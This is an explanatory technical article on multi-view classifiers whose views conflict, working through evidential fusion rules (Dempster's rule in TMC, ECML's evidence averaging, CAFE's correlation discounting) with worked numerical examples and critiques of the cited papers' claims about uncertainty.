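# Multi-view classification when the views conflict: trust-weighted fusion and what it does for safety

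## What is a multi-view classifier, and what counts as a conflict between views?

A multi-view classifier is a machine-learning system that assigns an object to one of several classes using more than one description of it. Each description is a view. An automated vehicle may perceive the road through cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser pulses). A hospital may hold both a magnetic resonance (MR) scan and a positron emission tomography (PET) scan of the same patient. Engineers combine views because each captures something the others miss, and the gain in accuracy can be large. In *Navigating Conflicting Views*, Lu, Buntine and colleagues (2024) classified photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes from three sets of image features. The best set alone gave about 75% accuracy, and all three together gave 82%.

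Views can also disagree. Low sun on a camera lens may lead one network to classify an object as a road sign when the lidar data indicate a lorry, and the classifier still has to output something. Han, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Trusted Multi-View Classification*, argued that such problems limit the use of these systems in computer-aided diagnosis and autonomous driving, because models that are accurate overall can still give unreliable answers when one view is poor, for instance when a sensor has failed. They proposed that a classifier should attach an uncertainty to each answer and to each view, so that a user can tell how certain the decision is and why.

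### Views, and how a classifier joins them

Several views can come from the same sensor. In Handwritten, a standard test set of 2,000 images of the digits 0 to 9, the six views of each digit are computed from a single image. They are 240 averages of pixel brightness over small windows, 76 Fourier coefficients of the character's shape, 216 profile correlations, 64 Karhunen–Loève coefficients (a compressed summary of the image), 47 Zernike moments (also shape descriptors) and 6 morphological features.

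Mud on a camera doesn't affect the lidar, but a smudge on the paper can alter all six descriptions of the digit at once. So disagreement between feature sets probably has less to do with a fault in one channel than with what each description leaves out. For example, 6 morphological numbers carry much less detail than 240 pixel averages.

Feature fusion, or early fusion, combines the views before classification. Its simplest form concatenates the features from all views into one vector and trains a single classifier on it. For a digit in the Handwritten dataset, that vector would have 649 entries. *A review on data fusion in multimodal learning analytics* (2025) found this form in most of the early-fusion studies it covers. Decision fusion, or late fusion, trains a separate classifier for each view and then combines their outputs. They can be combined by a majority vote, a plain average of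 the predicted probabilities or, as in *Multi-view mid fusion* (2025), an average that weights each view in proportion to its performance on training or validation data.

Both have costs. Feature fusion lets the classifier pick up relations between views, but it also produces a longer and noisier input, as *UL-DD* (2025), on a dataset for detecting drowsiness, points out. Raw data from different sensors also come in different scales, and *MMLF* (2024), on object detection from camera and lidar, adds that engineers may have to normalise them carefully first. Decision fusion tolerates noise in a single view better, and engineers can retrain or replace one view's model without touching the rest. In exchange, models that train apart learn nothing from each other's data and may miss whatever only shows up in the combination. (There are intermediate schemes too, which join the views partway through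 the network.)

Decision fusion also makes conflict easier to study, because it keeps a separate output for each view and any disagreement between them is visible. Feature fusion produces a single answer, which doesn't show on its own whether the views disagreed. The methods of Han and colleagues and of Lu and colleagues both use decision fusion, although Lu and colleagues also train the view networks on errors in the combined answer, so the networks influence one another. Some versions add a "pseudo-view", a single long vector of all the views' features that is treated as one more view, so feature fusion becomes one input among several.

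### Three sources of disagreement

Lu and colleagues define a conflict as a case where several views of an object lead to different predicted classes. Their definition does not include the cause of the conflict, but how a classifier should respond depends on that cause.

Sometimes one view is just bad data. *Reliable Conflictive Multi-View Learning* (Xu, Si and colleagues, 2024) describes a noisy view as one that belongs to none of the classes. The sensible response is to give that view less weight and rely on the others, which requires some way to tell that it is noisy. Xu and colleagues expect a noisy view to produce high uncertainty, and their test partly supports this. They added random noise to half the test items in CUB, a set of bird images with text descriptions. The classifier's uncertainty rose when the noise had a standard deviation of 1, 5 or 10, but at 0.1 it was much the same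 as on clean items. Uncertainty therefore doesn't reveal faint noise, though such noise may also do little harm.

A misaligned view is a different problem because its data are sound but belong to another item. Xu and colleagues give the example of a food review in which the text is about a sauce and the other views show a burger. Each network may be right about its own input and justifiably confident, so giving less weight to uncertain views doesn't help. Earlier methods either removed such items from the dataset as outliers or swapped in matching text from another item. That works for cleaning data, but not for a system that has to classify the item now. Xu and colleagues want the combined uncertainty to rise in this case, because the two outputs don't show which view to believe. Fixing the misalignment, where possible, requires checking which data belong together.

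In another kind of conflict, the dissenting view is correct because it alone captured the deciding evidence. Han and colleagues note that an MR image may be enough for one patient while another needs the PET image. No fixed weight for each scan is right for both patients. The classifier should follow the dissenting view here, even against a majority. Raising the uncertainty would be needlessly cautious, since the classifier already has the information it needs. Treating the dissenting view as an outlier would be worse, because it would discard the deciding evidence.

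A misaligned view and a decisive view can produce the same outputs, with one view confidently disagreeing with the rest. A noisy view can do this too, if its network happens to be confidently wrong about the noise. Xu and colleagues illustrate the problem with a thought experiment. Two observers watch coloured balls come out of a box, and one of them cannot tell red from green. A red ball appears, and observer A reports red while observer B reports green. Someone who knows that B is colour-blind should believe A. Someone who knows only that one of the two might be colour-blind should weigh them equally and, Xu and colleagues argue, should certainly not end up more confident after hearing both. The reports are the same in both cases, so the knowledge of which observer to trust has to come from somewhere other than this one pair of reports.

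### From a network's output to an opinion

A fusion rule needs more from each view than its favourite class. An ordinary classifying network ends in a softmax layer, which takes a raw score zₖ for each of K classes and computes

pₖ = exp(zₖ) ÷ (the sum of exp(z) over all classes).

The softmax outputs are positive and sum to one, so people tend to read the largest as the network's confidence. Han and colleagues object that this number is often high even when the prediction is wrong. The outputs also stay the same when the same number is added to every raw score, so the scores (0, 0, 0) and (5, 5, 5) both give one third to each class. Softmax therefore discards any information that the overall level of the scores may have carried about how much support the network found.

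Evidential deep learning, which Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir introduced in 2018, keeps that level. Han and colleagues apply it to every view separately. They replace the softmax layer with one that turns negative values into zero, and they treat the resulting non-negative numbers e₁, e₂ and so on as evidence: the amount of support that the input gives to each class. Adding one to each gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

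αₖ = eₖ + 1.

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over sets of class probabilities. A softmax layer returns one set, say (0.7, 0.2, 0.1), whereas a Dirichlet distribution assigns a density to every set. With no evidence, all its parameters equal one and every set is equally likely. As evidence accumulates, the distribution concentrates on a smaller range of sets.

Let S be the sum of the parameters, which is the total evidence plus K. The belief mass for each class and the uncertainty mass are then

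bₖ = eₖ ÷ S and u = K ÷ S.

The belief masses and the uncertainty mass together sum to one. The whole list is an "opinion", a technical term from subjective logic, a formalism for reasoning with incomplete evidence; it means these K + 1 numbers and nothing more. To get back to ordinary class probabilities, one takes the mean of the Dirichlet distribution:

pₖ = αₖ ÷ S = bₖ + u ÷ K.

In other words, each class keeps its own belief mass and receives an equal share of the uncertainty mass. (The equal share reflects an assumption that all classes are equally likely beforehand.)

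Han and colleagues give three examples with three classes. Evidence of (40, 1, 1) gives S = 45, an uncertainty mass of 0.07 and a probability of 0.91 for the leading class. Evidence close to zero for every class gives an uncertainty mass close to 1 and a probability of one third for each class. Evidence of (5, 5, 5) also gives probabilities of one third, but the uncertainty mass is only 0.17. The opinion therefore distinguishes an input that supports no class from one that supports every class equally, which class probabilities alone cannot do.

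Describing the uncertainty in the (5, 5, 5) case as still high is a bit generous. If the evidence rises to (50, 50, 50), the uncertainty mass drops to 0.02, even though the three classes remain exactly tied. The uncertainty mass, which subjective logic calls vacuity, measures how little evidence there is, not how evenly it divides among the classes. An opinion can therefore rest on a great deal of contradictory evidence and carry almost no uncertainty mass.

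Training data have class labels but no evidence labels, so the network has to learn evidence indirectly. For an item whose correct class has parameter α, the main part of the loss is ψ(S) − ψ(α), where ψ is the digamma function (close to a logarithm for large arguments). This is the usual cross-entropy loss averaged over the Dirichlet distribution, and it falls as the correct class gains evidence relative to the total. It would not reliably reduce the evidence for wrong classes by itself, so Han and colleagues add a penalty. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence (a measure of how much one distribution differs from another) between a flat Dirichlet distribution and the network's Dirichlet distribution with the correct class's evidence removed. It shrinks as the evidence for wrong classes approaches zero. Lu and colleagues use the same loss and phase in the penalty over the first ten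 passes through the data.

This training method doesn't include unfamiliar kinds of input, and researchers disagree about whether the network's evidence really shrinks when it receives one. When each view's network is trained separately, there is also nothing to keep their evidence on the same scale. *Are Independently Estimated View Uncertainties Comparable?* (2026) aims to solve this second problem.

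### Three observers and an iceberg

Lu and colleagues illustrate conflict with the *Titanic*. A captain, a dolphin and a polar bear each judge whether the ship's route is safe, which it is not. The captain may see only the tip of the iceberg, while the dolphin clearly sees the mass under the water. The figures in the example are illustrative. They help readers follow the arithmetic of different fusion rules, but they don't show how often real views behave like this.

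There are two classes, so K = 2. We can turn an opinion back into evidence by dividing K by the uncertainty mass to get S, then multiplying each belief mass by S. The captain's uncertainty mass is 0.10, so S is 20, and belief masses of 0.85 and 0.05 become 17 and 1 units of evidence.

| Observer | Belief: safe | Belief: unsafe | Uncertainty mass | Evidence (safe, unsafe) | Dirichlet parameters | Probability of "unsafe" |
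|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 | (17, 1) | (18, 2) | 0.100 |
| Dolphin | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | (2, 36) | (3, 37) | 0.925 |
| Polar bear | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.05 | (30, 8) | (31, 9) | 0.225 |

Two of the three observers favour the wrong answer. The polar bear is wrong and the dolphin is right, but they have the same uncertainty mass because each holds 38 units of evidence in total. The polar bear's evidence is more mixed, but that doesn't affect its uncertainty mass. A rule that gives most weight to the least uncertain observer would therefore weight the dolphin and the polar bear equally, and the captain slightly less.

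Lu and colleagues define conflict as either present or absent, but Xu and colleagues measure its degree for any pair of opinions. Their measure is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of class probabilities, multiplied by (1 − u) for each opinion. It ranges from 0 to 1 and is large only when the opinions differ and both rest on plenty of evidence. For the captain and the dolphin, the half-sum is 0.825, so the score is 0.825 × 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.71. The dolphin and the polar bear score 0.63. The captain and the polar bear, who agree on the class, score 0.11.

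The measure correctly identifies the dolphin as the observer that disagrees with the others, but it would give the same numbers if the dolphin had been looking at a different ship. The fusion rule determines how much each observer should contribute to the combined opinion. Han and colleagues chose Dempster's rule, which multiplies opinions together.

### Why accuracy is not enough

Accuracy is the share of test items for which the classifier's top class is correct. It doesn't show which answers are wrong, and a user needs to know that to pass a doubtful scan to a radiologist or slow a car down. Two other measures assess the quality of warnings about possible errors.

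Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between a classifier's confidence, usually the probability it assigns to its top class, and its accuracy. The tester sorts predictions into bins by confidence and finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. If a classifier assigns 95% confidence to each of a hundred predictions and eighty are correct, its ECE is 0.15.

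The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) for detecting errors is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong prediction has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, with ties counting half. A value of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% means that every wrong prediction is more uncertain than every correct one.

A classifier can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. Suppose it assigns 80% confidence to every item and is right 80% of the time. Its calibration error is zero and its AUROC is 50%, so its confidence matches its accuracy on average but is useless for finding the errors. Another classifier might assign 99% confidence when it is right and 98% when it is wrong. That ranks the errors perfectly, but if errors are common, anyone who takes the 98% at face value will be misled. The two measures may also use different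 outputs, since Lu and colleagues compute AUROC from the uncertainty score and calibration error normally uses the class probabilities.

Accuracy is a poor guide to AUROC in practice as well. Lu and colleagues ran Han and colleagues' TMC method on HMDB (human actions in 51 classes) and Scene15 (indoor and outdoor scenes). Accuracy was almost the same, at 73.3% and 74.0%, but AUROC was 82.6% on HMDB and only 62.6% on Scene15. Someone who checked the most uncertain answers first should therefore find the errors much faster on HMDB. Both test sets contain hundreds of errors, so these figures are reasonably reliable.

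A larger contrast in the same experiments deserves less weight. On Handwritten, TMC and ECML (the method of Xu and colleagues) both reached about 99.6% accuracy, yet AUROC was 99.2% for TMC and 79.1% for ECML. The test set holds 400 images, so each method made only one or two errors per run. The twenty-point gap is too wide to be explained by variation between runs, but it may be caused by the same couple of difficult digits every time.

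Accuracy, calibration error and AUROC are all averages over a test set. If the views agree on most items, a classifier can score well on all three and still handle the conflicting items badly.

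## Why can fused views be wrong and nearly certain at the same time?

Han and colleagues built TMC for views whose quality changes from one item to the next. Most earlier methods gave every view the same weight or learned one fixed weight per view during training, which assumes that a view's quality doesn't change. TMC has no such weights, and its fusion rule lets less uncertain opinions count for more. This works well when bad views are also uncertain, but badly when a view is confident and wrong, because the rule then favors the wrong opinion.

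### How Dempster's rule combines two views

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Trusted Multi-View Classification with Dynamic Evidential Fusion*, a longer version of the TMC paper, that there is no closed formula for merging several Dirichlet distributions into one. They instead turn each distribution into an opinion and combine the opinions with Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster began in 1967 and Glenn Shafer developed in 1976. The theory was already familiar in artificial intelligence. Zadeh (1986), in *A Simple View of the Dempster-Shafer Theory of Evidence*, described it as a promising way to handle uncertainty in expert systems, though hard to master.

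The full theory can assign mass to any set of classes, such as "a 3 or an 8", so K classes can have up to 2ᴷ masses. The reduced version in TMC keeps only one mass for each class and one for uncertainty. For ten digits, that is 11 masses instead of up to 1,024.

To fuse two views, the rule multiplies every mass in the first opinion by every mass in the second. A product of the same class with itself supports that class. So does a product of a class with the other view's uncertainty mass, because uncommitted mass contradicts nothing. The product of the two uncertainty masses stays uncertain. What remains are products of two different classes, which cannot both be true. The rule adds these up, calls the total C, throws them away, and divides everything else by 1 − C so that the masses again sum to one:

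b(k) = [b₁(k)·b₂(k) + b₁(k)·u₂ + b₂(k)·u₁] ÷ (1 − C)

u = u₁·u₂ ÷ (1 − C)

For the captain and the dolphin, C is 0.85 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.7675. The rule discards this contradictory mass, which is more than three quarters of the total. Rescaling the remaining 0.2325 to sum to 1 gives a belief of 0.387 in "safe", 0.591 in "unsafe" and an uncertainty mass of 0.022. The captain's uncertainty was 0.10 and the dolphin's was 0.05, so the fused opinion is less uncertain than either of theirs, even though they strongly disagree.

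The rule was still appealing because the formula returns one view's opinion unchanged if the other view has an uncertainty mass of 1. A broken sensor whose network finds no evidence therefore drops out without anyone having to detect the fault. Han and colleagues tested roughly this situation by adding random noise to half of the views. The comparison methods, which received all the views as one long vector, lost a lot of accuracy, while TMC lost much less. But the tests used only noise, not misaligned views.

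Extra views usually help. On PIE, a set of 680 photographs of 68 people's faces, Han and colleagues found that TMC reached 92.0% accuracy with three views and between 84.1% and 89.6% with only two. It is therefore reasonable for uncertainty to fall on average as views are added. But the rule lowers it on every item, including those where the views disagree.

### Why another view never raises the uncertainty

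The proof takes a few lines. The mass that survives consists of the products where both views name the same class, plus every product that involves an uncertainty mass. The second group comes to u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂, since the product u₁u₂ would otherwise count twice. So

1 − C = (the sum of b₁(k)·b₂(k) over all classes) + u₁ + u₂ − u₁u₂.

The first term is never negative, and neither is u₂ − u₁u₂, because u₁ is at most 1. So 1 − C is at least u₁ and, by the same argument, at least u₂. The first bound means that u₁u₂/(1 − C) is at most u₂, and the second means that it is at most u₁. The fused uncertainty therefore cannot exceed that of either view, whether or not the views agree.

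Han and colleagues prove that the fused uncertainty never exceeds that of either view, and they present this as a strength of the method. They also write that uncertainty increases when two opinions conflict. Both statements are correct, because the first compares the fused result with the original views and the second compares it with the result when the views agree. For two views with the captain's and the dolphin's uncertainty masses, the fused uncertainty is 0.005 if both put all their belief on the same class. If they put it all on different classes, the fused uncertainty is 0.034, which is about seven times higher but still below the dolphin's original 0.05. A user who sees 0.034 cannot tell that it is the highest value these two views could have produced.

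The same rule looks simpler when written as evidence. Dividing b(k) by u cancels the 1 − C, and since belief divided by uncertainty equals evidence divided by K, the formula becomes the one that Lu and colleagues use in their code:

e(k) = e₁(k) + e₂(k) + e₁(k)·e₂(k) ÷ K.

The first two terms add the two views' evidence for a class. The third term is large only when both views support the class. It shrinks when they disagree, at worst to zero, which leaves the sum of the first two. No term is negative, so the dolphin's 36 units for "unsafe" don't reduce the captain's 17 units for "safe". Because the dolphin also has 2 units for "safe", fusing the two views raises the evidence for "safe" from 17 to 36.

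### What the rule makes of the three observers

The order of fusion doesn't matter, so we can add the polar bear last. Its evidence is 30 for "safe" and 8 for "unsafe". Fusing it with the rest gives 36 + 30 + (36 × 30 ÷ 2) = 606 for "safe" and 55 + 8 + (55 × 8 ÷ 2) = 283 for "unsafe".

| Observers | Evidence (safe, unsafe) | Belief: safe | Belief: unsafe | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
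| Captain and dolphin | (36, 55) | 0.387 | 0.591 | 0.022 |
| All three | (606, 283) | 0.680 | 0.318 | 0.002 |

The classifier now wrongly outputs "safe", and its uncertainty mass is about 22 times smaller than that of the least uncertain observer. Lu and colleagues print the fused opinion as 0.68, 0.31 and 0.01. The exact values are 0.680, 0.318 and 0.0022, so the printed values seem to have been rounded to keep the total at one, which makes the uncertainty look more than four times larger than it is. They say the uncertainty should have risen above that of every observer to reflect the conflict among the opinions, but the formula can't produce that result with any three opinions.

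"Nearly certain" here means that the uncertainty mass is low. The probability of "safe" is only 0.68, so anyone who looks at it can see that the answer is doubtful. But someone who uses the uncertainty mass to decide which answers to check, which is the purpose TMC adds it for, gets no warning.

The probability is also more lopsided than the observers' own evidence. Added up without any bonus, they hold 49 units for "safe" and 45 for "unsafe", which is close to a tie. The rest comes from multiplication. For any number of views, the formula is the same as multiplying one factor per view:

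1 + e(k) ÷ K = the product of [1 + eᵥ(k) ÷ K] over all views v.

The factors for "safe" are 9.5, 2 and 16, which multiply to 304. Those for "unsafe" are 1.5, 19 and 5, which multiply to 142.5. The captain and the polar bear both give sizeable factors for "safe", while only the dolphin gives a comparable one for "unsafe". The rule therefore amplifies agreement and gives a majority a bigger advantage than its evidence alone would.

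Han and colleagues offer guarantees against harm from an added view, but these cover the easier cases. If the new view's belief in the correct class is at least as large as the largest belief in the existing opinion, fusion cannot lower the belief in the correct class. The dolphin meets this condition (0.90 against the captain's 0.85), and belief in "unsafe" rises from 0.05 to 0.59. The polar bear does not meet it, so a second guarantee applies, which limits the loss according to how uncertain the new view is. With an uncertainty mass of 1 the loss is zero, but the polar bear's uncertainty mass is 0.05, and the bound permits belief in "unsafe" to fall by as much as 0.56. It actually falls by 0.27, which is enough to reverse the answer. The bound tightens as the new view becomes more uncertain, so it is nearly useless for a confident one.

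### Two doctors and a brain tumour

Doubts about Dempster's rule are much older than TMC. In the standard example, which Lotfi Zadeh published in 1984, two doctors examine one patient. The first assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, and the second assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Neither leaves any mass uncommitted. The rule multiplies the doctors' masses and keeps only the products for compatible diagnoses. Here that leaves only the tumour, with 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. The conflict C is 0.9999, so the rule divides 0.0001 by 1 − C, which is also 0.0001, and returns a belief of exactly 1 in the tumour, which both doctors had thought very unlikely.

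The rule's defenders accept the arithmetic and blame the inputs. Daniel, in *Several Notes on Belief Combination*, argues that the rule requires independent, fully reliable sources. One doctor rules out concussion by giving it no mass, and the other rules out meningitis in the same way. If both are right, the tumour is the only diagnosis left, so the result should be certain. If there is any doubt about the doctors, one shouldn't apply the rule to these numbers. Daniel shows that a little caution changes the result greatly. He leaves 0.10 of the first doctor's mass and 0.14 of the second's uncommitted, moves another 0.05 to "meningitis or tumour", and gets 0.55 for concussion, 0.35 for meningitis and about 0.01 for the tumour.

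*Zadeh Example*, a tutorial for a free R package, also takes this side, citing R. Haenni's 2005 argument that the modelling was at fault. The tutorial gives each doctor a separate list of possible diagnoses and assumes that at least one doctor is right, whereas the original calculation assumes that both are. Almost all the mass, 0.98, then goes to "meningitis or concussion", and the tumour ends up with a probability of about 1%. This answer seems sensible, but it comes from dropping the assumption that both doctors are right.

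Critics argue that the inputs are not the whole problem. Dezert, Tchamova and Han built an electronic circuit, the "Z-box", to reproduce Zadeh's example with two independent and equally reliable sources, and they report that the measured result contradicts the one given by Dempster's rule. But equal reliability is a weaker condition than the full reliability Daniel requires, so the two sides may be arguing about different cases.

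The exact paradox cannot arise in TMC, because a network's evidence is finite and some uncertainty mass always remains. Suppose each doctor keeps 0.01 uncommitted and lowers the main diagnosis to 0.98. Dempster's rule now gives 0.49 for meningitis, 0.49 for concussion and 0.015 for the tumour, so it no longer favours the absurd diagnosis. But the uncertainty mass falls to 0.005, half of what either doctor had, even though the doctors contradict each other almost completely. This part of Zadeh's example still applies to learned classifiers.

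The defence also doesn't help TMC, because real views rarely meet its conditions. On the indoor and outdoor scenes in Lu and colleagues' experiments, the best single view was right about 75% of the time, far from fully reliable. The views aren't independent either, since all the views of a scene come from the same photograph.

### When several views repeat the same evidence

Daniel describes a doctor who takes two X-rays in one session because the first may not be sharp enough. The second X-ray repeats the same argument, whereas a laboratory test would add a new one. Similarly, when several sensors measure one property of a product, matching results amount to one piece of evidence, even though the measurements may be independent in the sense that no sensor affects another. He would not use Dempster's rule on strongly dependent sources even if they agreed perfectly.

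Repeating one view can reverse the fused answer. Suppose only the dolphin and the polar bear report on the *Titanic*'s route, and the dolphin's report prevails. If identical polar bears then join the first on the same ice floe, their repeated report can outweigh the dolphin's without adding any new evidence.

| Observers | Evidence (safe, unsafe) | Probability of "unsafe" | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|
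| Dolphin and one polar bear | (62, 188) | 0.75 | 0.008 |
| Dolphin and two | (1,022, 948) | 0.48 | 0.001 |
| Dolphin and three | (16,382, 4,748) | 0.22 | 0.0001 |
| Dolphin and four | (262,142, 23,748) | 0.08 | 0.00001 |

With one view supporting "bear", the fused answer is correct. Further "bear" views add no new information, but two in total are enough to make the answer wrong. With four, the wrong class gets 92% probability and almost no uncertainty mass remains, so even a user who reads only the class probability gets little warning.

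ETMC, the extended version of TMC, deliberately uses every feature twice, once in its own view and once in a pseudo-view that joins the features of all the views. Han and colleagues add the pseudo-view so that the classifier can learn from features in combination, and they fuse its opinion with the rest by Dempster's rule. The joined features clearly hold useful information, since accuracy improved by about four points on Scene15 and HMDB and by nearly two on PIE, though it was flat on Caltech101, a set of object photographs. But the fused opinion treats the pseudo-view as independent evidence, even though it repeats features from the other views.

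*Correlation-Aware Evidential Fusion for Trusted Multi-View Classification* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) gives a driving example. Two views show much the same scene ahead and support "safe". A third, from another angle, shows a cyclist and supports "danger". A rule that treats the three views as independent may count the same evidence for "safe" twice, so that it outweighs the evidence for "danger". The paper's method, CAFE, tries to measure this repetition and reduce it before fusion.

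CAFE first compares the views' evidence on the item. For each pair of views, it adds up the absolute differences in evidence over all classes. The captain and the polar bear differ by 13 units on "safe" and 7 on "unsafe", for a score of 20. The captain and the dolphin score 50, and the dolphin and the polar bear 56. Dividing each score by the total of 126 gives the pair's discount factor: 0.16, 0.40 and 0.44. CAFE then collects the other views' opinions at each view, multiplying their belief masses by the pair's discount factor and moving the remainder to their uncertainty mass, a form of trust discounting. The polar bear's opinion keeps 0.16 of its belief at the captain and 0.44 at the dolphin.

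The method combines the collected opinions with a milder rule than Dempster's. When two opinions are identical, this rule returns the same opinion unchanged. A small network then sets a weight for each corrected view and for an additional network that sees all views together. The final evidence is the weighted sum. During training, a penalty discourages large weights on two sources with similar evidence.

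Each discount factor is one pair's share of the total difference between views, so it depends on the number of views as well as on how similar they are. With two views, the only factor is always 1, so CAFE discounts nothing even if their evidence is almost the same. With six views, there are fifteen pairs and the average factor is 1/15, so even views with very different evidence lose most of their belief masses before the weighting network receives them.

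Wang and colleagues tested CAFE under heavy repetition by adding up to four copies of existing views to four datasets. With four copies, CAFE's accuracy fell by 3.4 points on average, ECML's fell by 33.0, and three other methods lost between 7.5 and 35.7. ECML averages the views' evidence and gives no bonus for agreement, so the problem isn't limited to Dempster's rule. Four copies make up a large share of an average, so the other views count for less.

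A smaller experiment on artificial data also measured confidence. One view identified class 1 and another identified class 2. Wang and colleagues then added two copies of a view that closely resembled the first. The baseline, which averaged the views' outputs, became 5.6 points more confident on class 1, while its accuracy fell by 0.4 points. On class 2, its confidence fell by 11.2 points and its accuracy by 4.3. CAFE's figures changed by at most about 1.2 points. Repetition thus made the baseline overconfident on class 1 and underconfident on class 2.

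On the six standard datasets without added copies, CAFE averaged 90.2% accuracy against 87.8% for the next best method. Most of that lead comes from Scene15, where CAFE scored 82.1% and the runner-up scored 74.7%. On three of the datasets, the lead was 0.2 points or less. On MSRCV1, the lead was 1.9 points, less than one image in a test set of 42.

CAFE's calibration error averaged 7.0%, compared with 18.9% for the next best method and 37.0% for TMC. On these datasets, TMC's error mostly reflects underconfidence, not the overconfidence one might expect from Dempster's rule. On 100Leaves, a set of leaves from 100 species, TMC was right 87.6% of the time but had a calibration error of 81.5%. Overconfidence can only come from wrong answers, and 12.4% of answers were wrong, so it can explain at most 12.4 points of that error. The rest must be underconfidence. Dempster's rule can still produce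 near-certain mistakes on particular items, but average calibration error is a poor way to look for them.

It is also unclear how much of CAFE's advantage comes from handling repetition. Without the evidence correction, accuracy fell by 9.2 points on 100Leaves and 1.9 on YouTube (video game clips), but stayed at 98.6% on Handwritten. Each Handwritten example consists of six descriptions of a single image, so one would expect plenty of repetition, though at 98.6% there was little room for any component to improve accuracy. Wang and colleagues also tuned the strength of the weight penalty separately for each dataset, from 0.05 for most to 10 for 100Leaves.

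CAFE infers repetition from similar evidence, but Daniel argues that similar values don't show dependence. He imagines three people working out the weather in Brest on 1 April 1910, one from the previous day's forecast, one from a postcard and one from a photograph in a journal. If all three sources indicate sunshine, the three beliefs may be numerically identical but still independent. Such agreement should increase confidence, but CAFE would discount it as repetition. The test with copied views can't reveal this problem because every agreement in it really is a repeat.

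## Which fusion rules let disagreement raise uncertainty?

Dempster's rule never raises the uncertainty when a view is added, even if that view contradicts the rest. Xu and colleagues call this unreasonable and argue that a reliable new view should lower the uncertainty, while an unreliable or conflicting one should raise it. They designed ECML to behave this way, but it raises the uncertainty only when the new view is itself uncertain, not when confident views conflict. Several later rules are meant to handle that case.

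### Why the classifier still has to decide

Engineers can remove conflicting items when they clean a dataset, but a recommender system has to predict a customer's preferences from whatever the customer posted, including a review whose text and photograph are of different dishes. Xu and colleagues therefore want every item, conflicting or not, to receive both a class and a reliability, which equals one minus the uncertainty mass.

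Their example of a colour-blind observer gives another reason to keep conflicting views. A box holds black, white, red and green balls, and observer B confuses only red with green. B's reports of black and white balls are as good as A's, so ignoring B altogether would waste sound information about those two colours.

Part of the conflict over the red ball also comes from the form of B's report. B can see only that the ball is "red or green", which doesn't contradict A's "red". *Multi-view Random-set Learning* (2026) similarly argues that most evidential methods push every view towards one class, even when the view can only narrow the choice to a group. The opinions in TMC and ECML can't assign mass to such a group, so B has to name one colour or split its evidence between the two.

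### Averaging the evidence

ECML combines two opinions as follows:

b(k) = [b₁(k)·u₂ + b₂(k)·u₁] ÷ (u₁ + u₂)

u = 2·u₁·u₂ ÷ (u₁ + u₂)

The rule multiplies each view's belief masses by the other view's uncertainty, so the less certain view counts for less. Xu and colleagues state in their first proposition that this is equivalent to averaging the two views' evidence. Averaging the evidence also averages the Dirichlet totals S, which equal K ÷ u₁ and K ÷ u₂. Dividing K by that average gives the formula for u in the second line, which is the harmonic mean of the two uncertainties.

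Their second proposition is that adding a new view lowers the original opinion's uncertainty if the new view is less uncertain than that opinion, and raises it if the new view is more uncertain. This is correct, because the fused value is below u₁ exactly when 2u₂ < u₁ + u₂, or u₂ < u₁. But neither the proposition nor the formula for u involves the classes that the views support.

Suppose two views of a two-class item each have 38 units of evidence, all for one class, so each has an uncertainty mass of 0.05. Averaging their evidence gives (38, 0) if they agree and (19, 19) if they conflict. The total is 38 in both cases, so the fused uncertainty is still 0.05. Only the class probabilities reflect the conflict. They are 0.975 and 0.025 when the views agree, and 0.5 each when they conflict.

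In their introduction, Xu and colleagues claim more than this, writing that they prove the fused reliability is lower than the views' own reliabilities when the views conflict. But the fused uncertainty is a harmonic mean, which always lies between its smallest and largest inputs, so it can never exceed the uncertainty of the most uncertain view. ECML does meet the weaker requirement of the colour-blind example, because fusing the opinions of two equally confident observers who disagree doesn't increase confidence.

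For the captain, the dolphin and the polar bear, the average evidence is about 16.3 for "safe" and 15 for "unsafe". The probabilities are nearly tied at 0.52 and 0.48, and the uncertainty mass is 0.06. This is a clear improvement on Dempster's rule, which gave 0.68 for "safe" and an uncertainty mass of 0.002. But the uncertainty mass would also be 0.06 if three observers with the same uncertainties all agreed.

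ECML computes a conflict score for two views by multiplying the distance between their class probabilities by their joint certainty. When Xu and colleagues replaced the first view of Handwritten digits with mismatched content, the scores showed the conflict between that view and the others. But ECML uses the score only in training, not in the fusion formula.

### The answer can depend on the order

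Xu and colleagues define fusion for more than two views as applying the two-view rule repeatedly. Bezirganyan, Sellami and colleagues (2024) prove in *Multimodal Learning with Uncertainty Quantification based on Discounted Belief Fusion* that each new step halves the weight of everything fused so far. If three views give evidence of 3, 5 and 10 for a class, fusing them in that order gives 7 and fusing them in reverse gives 5.25, while the ordinary mean is 6.

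With the three observers, the order changes the answer itself:

| Last observer to join | Fused evidence (safe, unsafe) | Answer | Uncertainty mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polar bear | (19.75, 13.25) | safe | 0.057 |
| Dolphin | (12.75, 20.25) | unsafe | 0.057 |
| Captain | (16.5, 11.5) | safe | 0.067 |

The last observer has half the total weight, and the fused result always agrees with it. Adding up the evidence from all the views and dividing once by their number fixes this. Xu and colleagues also describe their fusion layer as average pooling, and a layer that pools all views in one step doesn't have this problem. Bezirganyan and colleagues base their own method on the one-step version.

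### Training the views to agree

ECML's training loss has three parts. The first penalises errors in the fused opinion, the second penalises errors in each view's opinion, and the third is the sum of the conflict scores between all pairs of views, divided by the number of views minus one. Two constants weight the second and third parts.

Xu and colleagues train only on normal items, whose views all belong to the same object. They reason that any conflict between these views must be a mistake by one of the view networks, and that a classifier that keeps making such mistakes will treat normal items as conflicting. They attribute much of ECML's accuracy on normal test items to the third part of the loss.

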